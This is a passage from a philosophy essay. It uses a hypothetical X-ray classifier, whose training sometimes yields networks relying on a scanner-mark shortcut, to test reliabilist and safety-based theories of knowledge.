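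### How people would describe the process

In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) starts from how ordinary people classify ways of forming beliefs. He takes Conee and Feldman to predict that people won't agree on whether a belief came from a reliable process unless someone tells them which type of process to consider. Olsson expects people to agree even without being given a type, because psychologists have found that people tend to prefer categories of medium breadth. People shown a kitchen chair usually call it a chair. "Furniture" conveys very little about the object, and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". Similarly, Olsson expects people to say that a woman looking at a tree is "seeing" it, rather than "perceiving" it or "seeing it clearly".

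*A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (Jönsson 2013) reports three experiments. In two of them, people named belief-forming processes in their own words, and the results supported the existence of a preferred level of generality. The third concerned judgements of reliability. Olsson reports that everyone chose the same type for some examples, and that people's reliability ratings correlated strongly with their justification ratings.

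Goldman raised a difficulty for Olsson's proposal with an example in which John sees Susan, who is partly hidden. Seeing is reliable, but seeing someone who is partly hidden is not. However, only Susan's body is hidden, and seeing someone whose body is hidden but whose face is visible is reliable. Olsson therefore amended the rule to choose the broadest category that matches the most specific category under discussion in being reliable or unreliable. John's process is then "seeing". If Susan's face had been hidden, it would have been "seeing someone who is partly hidden".

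The X-ray networks fit the same pattern. Suppose that people regard reading X-rays with a neural network as reliable, and that the standard for reliability is 90%. At the new hospital, reading X-rays with a network from this company's procedure is unreliable (81.5%). Reading them with one of its sound networks is reliable, but reading them with one of its shortcut networks is not. By Olsson's amended rule, the deployed network's process is "reading an X-ray with a neural network", so its answer is reliable. A shortcut network's process would be "reading an X-ray with a network from this company's procedure", so its answer would be unreliable. The training procedure can therefore be the relevant type, but only for the shortcut networks' answers.

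These verdicts depend on which categories people have in mind. Before anyone discovered that the procedure yields two kinds of network, the procedure might have been the most specific category available, and in that case the deployed network's answer would have counted as unreliable. In this respect the proposal resembles Mark Heller's contextualism, which holds that the right type varies with the conversation.

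Lyons points out that without a lower limit on categories, the most specific one could contain only the belief in question, so its reliability would again depend only on whether that belief is true. Olsson thinks that people would soon stop inventing narrower categories. They may do so in conversation, but that doesn't show that the category they stop at is the correct one. Olsson accepts that a description of how people classify processes isn't a method for choosing the correct type. Jönsson's examples were also everyday human cases. People might agree just as much about neural networks, but the description they agree on might be "the computer read the X-ray", which doesn't distinguish one network from another.

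### Attractors

Another proposal takes the types from neuroscience. When a woman looks at a maple, several patterns of activity compete in her brain until one is strongest. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a changing system tends to move towards from nearby. According to this proposal, the type of process that formed her belief about the tree is the attractor that guided her brain activity. The type is like a racetrack, and each occasion of forming a belief is like a lap, which follows a slightly different path but stays on the track. Experience shapes attractors, so they overlap between people but aren't identical.

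Many image classifiers have no attractors of this kind, because activity passes through the layers only once. The closest equivalent is a typical pattern of activity that similar images produce. This pattern belongs to a particular network, and comparing it with another network's is difficult because their units don't correspond one to one. The proposal therefore fits the network view best. Training would matter because it creates the pattern, but it wouldn't be part of the type.

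Training is more like a system with attractors, since the weights change step by step and tend to settle in certain regions. Juneja and colleagues found clusters among fine-tuned BERTs. If each cluster counted as a type, networks from different seeds in the same cluster would share a method, which would be a version of the class view. But the neuroscientific proposal concerns activity while a belief is forming, so applying it to changes in the weights requires a separate argument.

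### Networks that work alike

The class view explains why some differences between networks seem to matter and others don't. If the company repeats the run with seed 41 and rounding changes the last digits of some weights, it gets a slightly different network. It would be strange to say that this network uses a different belief-forming method when it looks for the same shadows in the same way. A network that relies on the scanner mark instead of the lung shadow does seem to use a different method, even if its test score is the same.

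If a rival company's network is trained on other images but learns to look for the same lung shadows in the same way, its answers belong to the class too.

The hardest task for a defender of the class view is to say how similar two networks must be to share a method. Suppose one of the seventy sound networks looks for lung shadows but measures them poorly, and is right only 80% of the time at the new hospital. If it shares a method with the others, its answers may count as justified because the other networks do better. That is too lenient, as the procedure view was with shortcut networks. The defender can avoid this by counting precision of measurement as part of how a network works. But if she includes every such difference, each network will be in its own class, and her view will give the same verdicts as the network view.

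Real networks may also combine features, which makes them harder to sort into classes. A network might rely mostly on lung shadows and slightly on the scanner mark, and be right 88% of the time at the new hospital. The hospital could measure that accuracy with a few thousand X-rays, without deciding which class the network belongs to.

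## Does it matter how the method was acquired?

Even if the method behind the answer "ill" is the network alone, the training may still matter. When a doctor uses a rule of thumb, we can ask both how often the rule gives the right answer and how she came to rely on it. On the *acquisition view*, the network is the method, training is the process of acquiring it, and both have to be good enough. The thirty shortcut networks lower the reliability of the training but not the reliability of the deployed network, which is still 95% at the new hospital. The view has no standard name. It takes a condition that Alvin Goldman proposed for people and extends it to neural networks.

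### What belongs to a belief's history

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, called his theory "Historical Reliabilism" because it makes a belief's justification depend on how the belief came about. This seems to favor counting training, but Goldman also limited how much of the history counts. A belief's causes usually include events outside the believer, and he chose, "though with some hesitation", to restrict the process to "events within the organism's nervous system". His reason was that justification seems to depend on how well people handle the information that reaches them, which they do with equipment inside them.

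Training fits partly on each side of this distinction. It changes the network's own weights, much as learning changes a brain. But the company chose the images, labeled them with diagnoses, and ran the program that calculated each change.

It may not matter whether training is part of the method or the way the method was acquired, because Goldman's two main rules leave training out. Under the first, a belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input. The second covers processes that start from beliefs, such as reasoning. Those beliefs must be justified, and the process must usually give true results when they are true. An X-ray image isn't a belief, so the first rule applies to the network. The process that immediately produces the network's answer is the one-second calculation.

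A defender of the procedure view could reply that this looks only at the last stage, which Goldman thought was not enough. He describes someone who reasons well from a set of beliefs, some of them unjustified. The conclusion is justified in one sense, which he calls "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", but knowledge requires the rest of the history to be sound too. In that example, however, the earlier fault is an unjustified belief, so the second rule already covers it. Training gives the network no beliefs to reason from, so a further principle is needed to make training count. Goldman supplied one seven years later.

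### A condition on acquired methods

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman distinguished basic mental processes from methods, such as algorithms and techniques. Rabinowitz explains in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (2005) that people acquire methods through second-order processes, and that a belief formed with a method is fully justified only if the believer acquired the method properly.

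Markusović (1987), in *The Idea of Epistemics*, gives the corresponding condition for knowledge. An acquired process or method can generate knowledge only if an appropriate second-order process is responsible for acquiring or sustaining it. A second-order process is appropriate if a high enough proportion of the processes it generates are reliable. Markusović's example is a man who solves a mathematical problem with a perfect algorithm that he accepted on blind faith in some authority, so his correct answer doesn't count as knowledge.

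If the trained network is an acquired method and training is the second-order process, the network's answers at the new hospital are knowledge only if both the network and training are reliable. The network is right 95% of the time there, so it is reliable. But only 70 of the 100 training runs produce a reliable network. If the standard is 90%, training isn't reliable, so the network's answers aren't knowledge.

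But Rabinowitz notes that Goldman listed several ways to measure second-order reliability and didn't choose between them. Rabinowitz adopts the share of true beliefs among all those that the acquired methods produce. For the company's training, that share is 81.5% at the new hospital, the same figure that the procedure view uses. This measure can differ from Markusović's much more than it does here. If every network from some other procedure were right 85% of the time, and a reliable network had to be right 90% of the time, that procedure would score 85% on Rabinowitz's measure and zero on Markusović's.

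Markusović's measure suits the acquisition view better, because it treats training as a way of producing networks and measures how many of them are good. On Rabinowitz's measure, the acquisition view becomes the procedure view with an extra requirement, which can still change whether an answer is justified. With a standard of 80%, even a shortcut network's answers at the new hospital are justified on the procedure view, but they are unjustified on the acquisition view because the network itself fails the first test.

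The second test also depends on the range of images. All 100 networks are reliable on ordinary images, so for those images the training is as good as it could be. Someone who holds the acquisition view therefore has to choose a range for the network and a range for the training, and it isn't obvious that the two should be the same.

The words "or sustaining" also matter. Suppose the new hospital tests the network on 1,000 of its own X-rays, which have no scanner mark, and would have rejected any network that scored below 90%. The test would almost certainly have excluded all thirty shortcut networks. If it counts as a second-order process, it now sustains the use of the network, and the condition is met. The network's answer on Tuesday, after the test, could then be knowledge even though the same answer on Monday was not, and the weights haven't changed. A defender might accept this, since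 people also improve their position by checking a method they learned carelessly. But the network, unlike a person who checks her own method, learns nothing about its method from the test.

### Native or acquired?

The condition applies only to acquired methods, so it matters whether a trained network is an acquired method. In *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Alston takes Goldman to separate processes from methods roughly by whether they are native or acquired, but adds that Goldman isn't very clear about how he draws this distinction. Mattey's *Reliabilism*, lecture notes on a 1988 paper by Goldman, describes processes as "wired-in" and methods as explicit ways of drawing inferences, such as using statistics or reading an instrument.

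The X-ray network doesn't fit either description well. It learned to detect lung shadows, which suggests that the ability is acquired. But it never adopted a rule or followed one explicitly, and its weights have been fixed since the hospital installed it. From the hospital's point of view, the ability is built in. If that makes the ability native, the 1986 condition doesn't apply to it, and the acquisition view loses its main support.

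Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, gives a reason to count a network's method as acquired. Even an ordinary perceptual belief, such as that there is a chair in the room, requires the concept of a chair, which people have to learn. Hatfield concludes that much of what Goldman treats as basic perception belongs with learned methods. By the same reasoning, a network acquires its method of reading X-rays if it starts with random weights and has to learn what a diseased lung looks like.

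However, Hatfield also doubts that the second test makes sense. Goldman could reply that we should evaluate the basic processes by which people learn concepts and methods, but Hatfield thinks these processes probably have no reliability of their own. Theories of learning put no limits on whether what someone learns is true. Hatfield compares the human learner to a general-purpose machine whose success depends on its program, most of which is supplied by the person's culture.

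This is true of the algorithm that trains neural networks. If the company had swapped the labels "ill" and "healthy" in its data, the same algorithm would have produced networks that were wrong about nearly everyone. The algorithm has no success rate until someone supplies the data. A training procedure, as defined here, includes the data, so one can measure how often it yields a reliable network. But then the second test evaluates how the company collected its images as well as how the network learns, just as, on Hatfield's account, an evaluation of human learning has to include the learner's culture. If the company had removed the scanner mark from its images, the same algorithm might have produced sound networks in all 100 runs.

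### The student and the teachers

Suppose a school has ten arithmetic teachers. Seven teach long division correctly, and three teach a faulty version that leaves out any zero in the middle of an answer. Nobody has noticed the fault because no textbook exercise has such an answer. The school assigns pupils to teachers at random, and Maya gets one of the seven. Years later she divides 1,224 by 12 and gets 102, where a pupil taught by one of the other three would have got 12.

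Most people would probably say that Maya knows the answer. Someone who accepts the 1986 condition can agree by describing the second-order process as learning from a competent teacher. But they could equally describe it as learning from whichever teacher the school assigns, which works only 70% of the time. So the generality problem applies to how a person acquired a method as well as to the method itself.

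The deployed network has nothing like the competent teacher. Seed 41 contains no knowledge of lungs to pass on. A closer parallel is a school whose only teacher explains division ambiguously, so that seven in ten pupils learn the correct method and three in ten learn the one that drops zeros. If Maya is one of the seven, the only natural description of how she learned is one with a 70% success rate. Yet she still seems to know that the answer is 102, because she reached it by steps that always work. Someone might say that this is only because she understands division and could check the result by multiplying. A pupil who follows the steps by rote is more like the network, and some people may be less sure that he knows the answer. But if he also knows it, the second-order condition is too strong.

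The man who accepts an algorithm on blind faith seems different, but we can explain why without appealing to success rates. When he accepts the result, he relies on an unjustified belief that the algorithm is correct, so Goldman's 1979 rule about unjustified inputs already covers him. The network doesn't rely on any belief about whether its own weights are good. So the best-known kind of example in favour of the condition gives little reason to apply it to networks.

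### Explaining success and usually succeeding

Someone sympathetic to the acquisition view could require only that training explain why this network succeeds, which is weaker than requiring that training usually succeed.

The deployed network meets this requirement. In its training run, most images with lung shadows came with the diagnosis "ill". Whenever the network underestimated the probability of illness for such an image, the algorithm adjusted the weights, and over many steps this made the network respond to shadows. That is why it classifies patients correctly at the new hospital. This explanation holds however the other 99 runs went, so a sound network from an unreliable procedure can meet the weaker requirement without meeting the stronger one.

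A training procedure can also be reliable without explaining why a particular network works. Suppose a procedure yields a sound network in 99% of runs. One run goes wrong and yields a shortcut network, but a hardware fault then scrambles some of its weights and, by an enormous coincidence, turns it into a sound one.

Theories of *proper function* are closer to the weaker requirement. Alvin Plantinga uses *warrant* to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. He holds that a belief has warrant only if the believer's faculties are working as they should, according to a design plan that aims at truth. In *Warrant*, he describes a design plan as the way a thing is supposed to work, and says that computers and cars have one, as organisms do. A company that builds an X-ray classifier intends it to detect disease, so one could say that a shortcut network, which detects scanner marks, isn't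 working as it should. But nobody designed the details of either the shortcut network or a network that detects disease, and one could also say that both work as their training left them.

Peter Graham explains a process's function without appealing to a designer. In *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), Graham argues that a process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs if it persists partly because it reliably forms them. When a process with this function is working normally, the beliefs it forms have a kind of justification that Graham calls entitlement. In *Warrant, Functions, History*, Graham adds that natural selection isn't the only source of functions, and that other sources can create them much faster. Training might be such a source, though Graham writes about living things.

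If it is, the sound and shortcut networks both have the function. Each classifies 95% of ordinary images correctly, and training kept its weights because they produced correct answers. So proper function doesn't distinguish the two kinds of network, which is a drawback for anyone who hoped it would. They differ in how they perform without the scanner mark, and the first test is enough to show that.

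Natural selection also gives a reason to prefer the weaker requirement. Selection explains why people see well, and it would be strange to say that they know what they see only if evolution, rerun from the beginning, would usually produce good eyes.

### Swampman and guessed networks

Both requirements concern how a method came about. Philosophers test such requirements with Swampman, a character Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of a living man. Swampman's eyes and brain work as well as anyone's, but he didn't evolve, grow up or learn anything. He looks at a tree and believes there is a tree in front of him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* has a section on Swampman because the case is a standard objection to Plantinga's theory.

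Anyone who thinks knowledge requires a method with the right history faces two awkward options. She can deny that Swampman knows there is a tree, although he sees it as clearly as anyone could, or she can explain how he meets the requirement, which makes it less clear what the requirement excludes. Graham's definition suggests a compromise. If Swampman survives for a while because his eyes inform him correctly, their reliability begins to explain why they persist, and so they acquire a function, though they have none when he first opens them.

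Machine learning has something a little like Swampman. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) produced networks by "guess and check". A program picked all the weights at random, again and again, until the resulting network classified every training image correctly. It never adjusted a weight to reduce the error. With small training sets, the networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as networks trained in the usual way.

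The training sets had to be small because a random network quickly becomes less likely to label every image correctly as the number of images grows. If every combination of answers to 20 images with two possible labels were equally likely, about one random network in a million would get all 20 right. For 1,000 images, no computer could try enough networks.

The answers of a guessed network seem to have no lower standing than those of a trained network that works in the same way. If so, it isn't essential that the data shaped the weights step by step. But a guessed network still has a relevant history. The program kept it because it classified the training images correctly, which is enough for a function on Graham's definition. That check also explains why the program ended up with a network that works rather than one of the many that don't.

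The true counterpart of Swampman is a network deployed without the check. Suppose the company deploys its first random draw, and the weights happen to match those of the sound network from seed 41. This network fails both historical requirements, because nothing in its past explains its success and drawing weights at random almost never produces a reliable network. Yet it would give every patient the same answer as the seed 41 network, based on the same lung shadows. On the network view and the class view, the two networks' answers have the same standing.

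Guess and check also shows how much a second-order process's score depends on what we count as part of the process. If the process is a single random draw, its success rate is close to zero, but if it includes drawing again until a network passes the check, its success rate on images like the training images may be as high as that of ordinary training.

### Learning and innate constraints

A theory can also make history matter by requiring a certain kind of origin, regardless of how often that origin leads to success. Lyons made a proposal of this sort in 2009, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in response to the case of Norman. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Many philosophers think this belief isn't justified, although a reliable process produced it.

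Lyons replies that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from a *primal system*. Such a system must have developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and it must not reach its outputs through reasoning that the believer can observe. People who hear about Norman tend to assume that his power appeared suddenly, perhaps because of radioactive waste or a neurosurgeon's prank. If it did, it isn't a primal system. Lyons similarly requires perceptual systems to have a "normal" origin in the interplay of learning and innate constraints.

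A trained network seems to meet the condition about origin, if its architecture can count as the innate constraints. The thirty shortcut networks seem to meet it too, since Lyons doesn't require that the learning would usually have gone well. The network that became sound through a hardware fault would fail the condition, because its ability, like Norman's, came from an accident. The company's random draw would also fail. Guess and check is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether choosing among finished networks counts as learning.

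Lyons's condition therefore leads to the same verdict on the deployed network as the network view does, so it offers little support for the claim that the other seeds count against the network's answers.

### The case against any requirement

Alston thinks reliabilists should treat a belief-forming process as a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and needn't worry about what happens inside "the black box" as long as it is generally reliable. He describes Sam, who keeps finding himself with firm beliefs about the weather in distant places, for instance that it is raining in Bombay. Sam has no idea where these beliefs come from, but they are almost always right, for long enough to rule out luck. Alston is confident that Sam knows what the weather is like in these places. He doesn't ask how Sam got this ability, and apparently doesn't think he needs to.

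Alston does deny that Sam's beliefs are justified, but his reason is that Sam isn't aware of anything he bases them on, not how Sam acquired his method. If justification requires such awareness, the X-ray network may have no justified beliefs, regardless of how it was trained.

An opponent also has to explain what is wrong with a method that works only by a fluke. Mattey reports Roderick Chisholm's objection, in which someone reads tea leaves at exactly 2:17 one Friday afternoon to learn how many planets there are. If she does this once and gets the right number, her method has a perfect record. Goldman answers that nobody uses a method with the exact time built into it, and that even if someone did, she couldn't have acquired it in a suitable way. But the point about acquisition isn't needed if reliability depends on more than the actual record. For Alston, a process is reliable if it *would*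 yield mostly true beliefs over a long and varied series of cases. Reading tea leaves fails that test, and the deployed network passes it at both the old hospitals and the new one.

The company may still seem to have got lucky, but Goldman gives a reason not to treat this as a fault in the network's answers. As Mattey explains, Goldman's theory allows a person to be justified partly by luck, because whether her methods are reliable in the world she lives in can depend on luck. Goldman defends this by noting that luck affects other evaluations too. We may call someone a good artist partly because of her talent or training, and she may have been lucky to get either. Likewise, the network is good even if the company was lucky to have it. This defense is in tension with Goldman's own condition on acquired methods, which excludes some lucky ways of getting a good method but leaves room for other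 kinds of luck.

The success rate of training matters most when training happens again. If the company retrained its network every month with a new seed and deployed each one without further checks, the chance of a year without a shortcut network would be 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. The new hospital would be right to refuse such a system. An opponent of the acquisition requirement can agree, but still hold that if this month's network is sound, the risk of a bad one next month doesn't make this month's diagnoses any worse.

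## How should "same method" be read in the safety condition?

Many epistemologists use the safety condition to explain why luck can rule out knowledge, since someone who could easily have been wrong was lucky to be right. The company could easily have deployed one of the thirty shortcut networks, which would have answered "healthy" for the same ill patient. On the procedure view, the deployed network's answer therefore looks true but unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on both what the method is and which errors the condition counts.

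### Three versions of the condition

In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus (2012) quotes Duncan Pritchard's version of the safety condition, on which someone knows something only if her belief is true in nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds in which she forms it "in the same way as she does in the actual world". A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and a nearby one is, roughly, a way they could easily have been.

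The clause about method excludes irrelevant mistakes. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* reports an example in which a woman sees that a man is sitting. If he had been standing, a liar might have told her he was sitting, and she would have believed it. She still knows he is sitting, because she would have made that mistake by trusting the liar, not by looking.

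Ernest Sosa states safety as a conditional: if S were to believe p, p would be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every true belief would meet this condition on the standard theory of such conditionals, because the closest world to the actual one is the actual one itself. Sosa therefore requires p to be true in all close worlds in which S believes it by the same method.

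Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. In a later version, if someone knows p, then any proposition close to p that she believes in a close case, on a basis close to her actual one, must also be true. Williamson and Sosa allow no false beliefs in close cases, while Pritchard allows a few, but none in the closest cases.

### Changing only the seed

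Let p be the proposition that this patient is ill. If we leave out similar propositions and similar methods, the condition is:

for every nearby situation w, if the network believes p by method M in w, then p is true in w.

Call this *simple safety*. Suppose the procedure view is correct, so M is the company's training procedure, with the seed left open, followed by classification of the X-ray. The patient is ill and the deployed network believes she is. Consider any situation that differs from the actual one only in the seed and its effects on the network.

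1. The seed has no effect on the patient's lungs, so she is still ill.
2. The network that this seed produces answers either "ill" or "healthy".
3. If it answers "ill", it believes p, and p is true.
4. If it answers "healthy", it doesn't believe p, so the condition doesn't apply.

No situation of this kind contains a false belief that the patient is ill, so changing the seed alone can't make the deployed network's belief unsafe, even though thirty of the hundred runs would have misdiagnosed her. This follows from the definition, although the epistemologists who proposed it were writing about people and didn't draw this conclusion.

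The argument assumes that the seed doesn't affect whether p is true. It wouldn't work for a language model's belief that its own seed was odd, because changing the seed could make that belief false. It also covers only situations where the patient's health stays the same.

Suppose instead that the patient's health and the seed could both easily have been different. On the procedure view, the thirty shortcut networks still don't make the deployed network's correct answer "ill" unsafe, because they never give that answer at the new hospital. But they would make its correct answer "healthy" unsafe. If a healthy patient could easily have been ill, then in some nearby situation he is ill and a shortcut network calls him healthy. This difference is odd, since the deployed network reached both answers in the same way. It suggests that simple safety doesn't capture what the procedure view's defenders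 are worried about.

### False answers to similar questions

Simple safety has a similar problem with mathematics. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. She ends up believing the first, which is true in every possible world, so she couldn't have believed it falsely. But she doesn't know it, because she could just as easily have believed the second, which is false. When only the seed varies, "this patient is ill" is like the first equation because it stays true whatever the seed is.

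The usual solution is to count other false beliefs that the method could easily have produced. *Against global method safety* (Bernecker 2018) describes an account on which a true belief that p is safe, and is knowledge, if and only if the believer's method yields only true beliefs about p and relevantly similar propositions in all nearby worlds. If the method is the training procedure, the thirty shortcut networks now count, because each would have used it to form the false belief that the patient is healthy.

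Bernecker thinks that this condition is too restrictive, and gives three reasons:

- Some methods can produce only one belief, so the believer may have no knowledge of similar propositions by the same method.
- A single method can produce a precise belief that is unsafe and a vaguer one that is safe. For example, a network that measures lung shadows might easily be wrong that a shadow is 14 millimetres wide, but not that it is wider than 5 millimetres.
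- Reasoning seems to be more reliable about some subjects than others. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if … then" rule, and their success varies widely with what the rule is about.

The second and third objections concern errors about other propositions. A defender of the procedure view can avoid them by counting only false answers to the *same* question. The shortcut networks' errors would still count, since those networks would have been wrong about this patient.

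We have good reason to count at least those answers. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to choose between "ill" and "healthy" for a patient whose disease is so advanced that she couldn't easily have been healthy. If the coin lands on "ill", the doctor's belief satisfies simple safety, but he doesn't know that she is ill.

This doesn't yet favour the procedure view over the network view. The doctor tosses his coin to answer the question, so the toss is part of any plausible description of his method, but the company drew its seed a year before the patient arrived. If the method is the deployed network, it always answers "ill" to the same question about the same image, and the other seeds are irrelevant even when the condition counts false answers.

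The full global condition is also a problem for the network view. The deployed network misdiagnoses 5% of patients at the new hospital. If all of their X-rays count as nearby, and the condition allows no errors, then none of the network's answers is safe. A defender of the network view could allow some errors, as Pritchard does, or count as nearby only X-rays that closely resemble this patient's. A diagnosis based on a clear lung shadow might then be safe, while one based on a faint shadow near the network's threshold might not be.

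### The atomic clock

If the choice of method determines which errors count, the safety condition needs a rule for telling methods apart. The most detailed dispute about such a rule is about an example in which a clock could easily have stopped.

In Bogardus's case, Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office. It keeps time with a sensor that detects changes in caesium atoms. A radioactive isotope nearby could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith usually arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, looks at the clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22.

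Bogardus argues that Smith knows the time. The clock is working perfectly, she knows how good it is, and it isn't right by accident. But her belief is unsafe, because the isotope could easily have decayed already. If it had, and she had looked at the frozen clock a minute earlier or later, she would have falsely believed that it was 8:22. If both claims are right, knowledge doesn't require safety.

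Fernando Broncano-Berrocal agrees that Smith knows the time, but denies that her belief is unsafe. In his view, reading a working clock and reading a stopped one are different methods, even though Smith can't tell them apart. She could easily have used a bad method, but the method she did use could not easily have misled her. Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, quote the principle behind this reply, which he calls R4. It treats two methods as the same if and only if:

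1. they are equally reliable about the same subject matter in the same range of circumstances;
2. they have the same basic source, such as vision, testimony or memory;
3. the circumstances in which the second forms the belief are among those in which the first is reliable.

A working clock and a stopped clock fail the first test, since only the working one is reliable. They also fail the third, since the working clock's reliability doesn't extend to circumstances in which it has stopped.

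Bogardus and Marxen raise four objections. The first is that R4 seems to rule out unreliable methods altogether. Suppose someone predicts an election from the pattern in coagulating cheese, a method that isn't reliable in any circumstances. The third test can't be met, so two uses of the cheese would count as different methods, and even a single use wouldn't count as the same method as itself. If she can't repeat the method, there are no nearby situations in which it goes wrong, so a lucky prediction would count as safe.

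Second, different methods can pass all three tests. Someone can multiply by the usual long method or by drawing a lattice, and do equally well either way. R4 would count these as one method. A defender could try to distinguish them by tiny differences in reliability, but then someone who improved slightly with daily practice would be using a new method each day.

Third, R4 leads to a dilemma about fake barns. Henry is driving through an area full of barn facades and happens to look at the only real barn. Most philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn. But if reading a working clock and reading a stopped one are different methods, looking at a real barn and looking at a fake one seem to be too. Henry's belief would then be safe, even if he had just mistaken forty facades for barns. If Broncano-Berrocal says Henry used the same method every time, it is unclear why Smith's methods should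 differ.

Their last objection is that methods can fail in bad circumstances. A pocket calculator is reliable on dry land but not at the bottom of the ocean. We would naturally say that someone who takes it underwater is using the same method where it doesn't work, but by R4's third test she is using a different one.

R4 separates the sound X-ray networks from the shortcut networks if the range of circumstances includes the new hospital, where only the sound ones are reliable. If the range includes only ordinary images, all 100 networks are 95% reliable and have the same source, so under R4 they all use the same method. The second objection then applies again, because the two kinds of network respond to different features.

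The last objection is even more damaging here. We would naturally describe a shortcut network's method as one that stops working where there is no scanner mark. R4 implies instead that moving the network to the new hospital changes its method, although its weights and everything it does with an image stay the same. R4 is therefore a poor basis for the network view, even though the view's defenders would welcome its verdict about the deployed network.

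Bogardus and Marxen admit some attraction to Broncano-Berrocal's approach. A taxi with a sober driver and the same taxi with a drunk driver can seem like two ways of getting home, or like one way in different circumstances. They choose the second description because of the problems with R4. One could accept their objections and still think another rule distinguishes the cases better.

### Is the seed like the isotope?

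The isotope threatens a clock that already exists and that Smith is using to tell the time. The seed determined which network would exist, and it had its effect a year before the diagnosis. When the patient's X-ray arrives, nothing is about to make the sound network rely on a shortcut.

Bogardus thinks this kind of difference is crucial. Juan Comesaña had earlier proposed a counterexample to safety in which a guest asks Judy the way to a Halloween party. Judy sends everyone down the left road, but if she sees Michael, she will send him the same way and then have the party moved. The guest nearly disguised himself as Michael. He gets correct directions and seems to know where the party is, though he could easily have ended up with a false belief.

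Bogardus replies that the guest was in danger only until he gave up the disguise, so he was safe by the time he spoke to Judy. Similarly, someone who finds a gas mask just before poison gas fills the room narrowly escapes death, but can then breathe safely. Drawing the seed is like the guest's decision about the disguise. On this reasoning, the company risked getting a shortcut network, but the danger had passed long before the network diagnosed anyone.

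Comesaña says that Judy's testimony was reliable but not *reliably* reliable, because it would have been unreliable if the guest had chosen the disguise. Similarly, the deployed network is reliable, but the company's procedure doesn't reliably produce reliable networks. Philosophers often distinguish luck in having an ability, such as good eyesight, from luck in a belief's truth, and think that only the second rules out knowledge.

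To match the isotope case more closely, suppose the hospital's computer is due to replace the deployed network with one trained from a new seed at a random moment between 8:20 and 8:25. At 8:22 the old network, which is sound, correctly answers "ill". A shortcut network could easily have replaced it by then. Bogardus would presumably say that the answer is still knowledge but that the threat of replacement makes it unsafe, while Broncano-Berrocal would say that the replacement would have used a different method.

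Even this case differs from Smith's in one respect, because her frozen clock would have given the same answer at a time when it was false, whereas the replacement network would have given a different answer about a patient who was still ill. Simple safety therefore counts the clock's possible error but not the network's. The procedure view needs a version of safety that counts false answers to the same question, even when the threat is as immediate as in Smith's office.

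### A network that repeats its answer

If we describe the method very narrowly, the deployed network's answers count as safe, but so do the answers of networks that shouldn't qualify. Suppose the company had deployed a shortcut network, which correctly calls a healthy patient at the new hospital healthy because his X-ray has no scanner mark. A locked network always gives the same answer to the same image, so if we define its method as applying these weights to exactly this image, it will never give this patient a different answer, and its answer counts as safe.

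Perhaps nobody whose X-ray looked exactly like this could easily have been ill, because the disease would have left a shadow. If so, the method yields no false belief in any nearby situation, and the shortcut network's belief is safe even though its output did not depend on whether there was a shadow.

The defender of the network view can keep the weights fixed and vary the image. If this patient had been ill, his X-ray would have shown a shadow, and the shortcut network would still have answered "healthy". That makes its belief unsafe if he could easily have been ill. But he may be so healthy that he couldn't easily have been, in which case this possibility doesn't make the belief unsafe. 3:16 AM reports a similar example of Hawthorne's, in which an optimist believes that the lion in front of him won't attack. He doesn't realize that someone has glued the lion to the ground. He is in no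 danger of being attacked, so his belief is in no danger of being false, but he doesn't seem to know that it's true.

To exclude the shortcut network's lucky answer in every case, a defender of the network view must also consider *other* patients, as a reliabilist must when she judges a network on a single image. This means going beyond simple safety to some form of global method safety, which has the problems Bernecker describes. Defenders of the procedure view also have a reason to go beyond simple safety, because they must consider other networks.

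Goldstein and Hawthorne describe the general trade-off in *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods*. Defining methods more broadly makes it harder to know anything, because errors by unrelated versions of the method count against a belief. But if we define them more narrowly, it becomes easier for someone to use a method that could not have produced any other belief, which leaves the global condition with no other beliefs to check.

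### Methods inside and outside the believer

Epistemologists also disagree about whether a method can include facts outside the believer. *Internalists* define a method by what happens inside her, usually her experiences. *Externalists* also allow outside facts, such as whether the clock she looks at is running.

Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh that is closer to the seed than the atomic clock is. Experimenters studying memory randomly assign a woman to a group that drinks ordinary orange juice, while other groups get juice containing a chemical that impairs memory without their noticing. She sees seven flashes of light and correctly believes that there were seven. If she had been in another group, she would have seen six and believed that there were seven.

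Neta and Rohrbaugh think she knows how many flashes there were, and take this to be a counterexample to safety. Williamson replies that the chemical changes the basis of her belief enough that the two cases are not similar. By the same reasoning, a sound network and a shortcut network would not count as similar cases, since a random draw had determined how each one processes images before it received the patient's image.

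Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a problem for Williamson's reply. Williamson also holds that when someone deduces a conclusion, her method for believing it includes her methods for believing the premises. Suppose the woman consults tea leaves and guesses that her juice was ordinary. She combines this with her belief about the flashes, and deduces from the two together that the juice was ordinary. Her method for this conclusion includes her method for counting the flashes, which includes having drunk ordinary juice. She could not have used this method and been wrong, so her conclusion is safe. But surely she can't learn what was in her glass this way.

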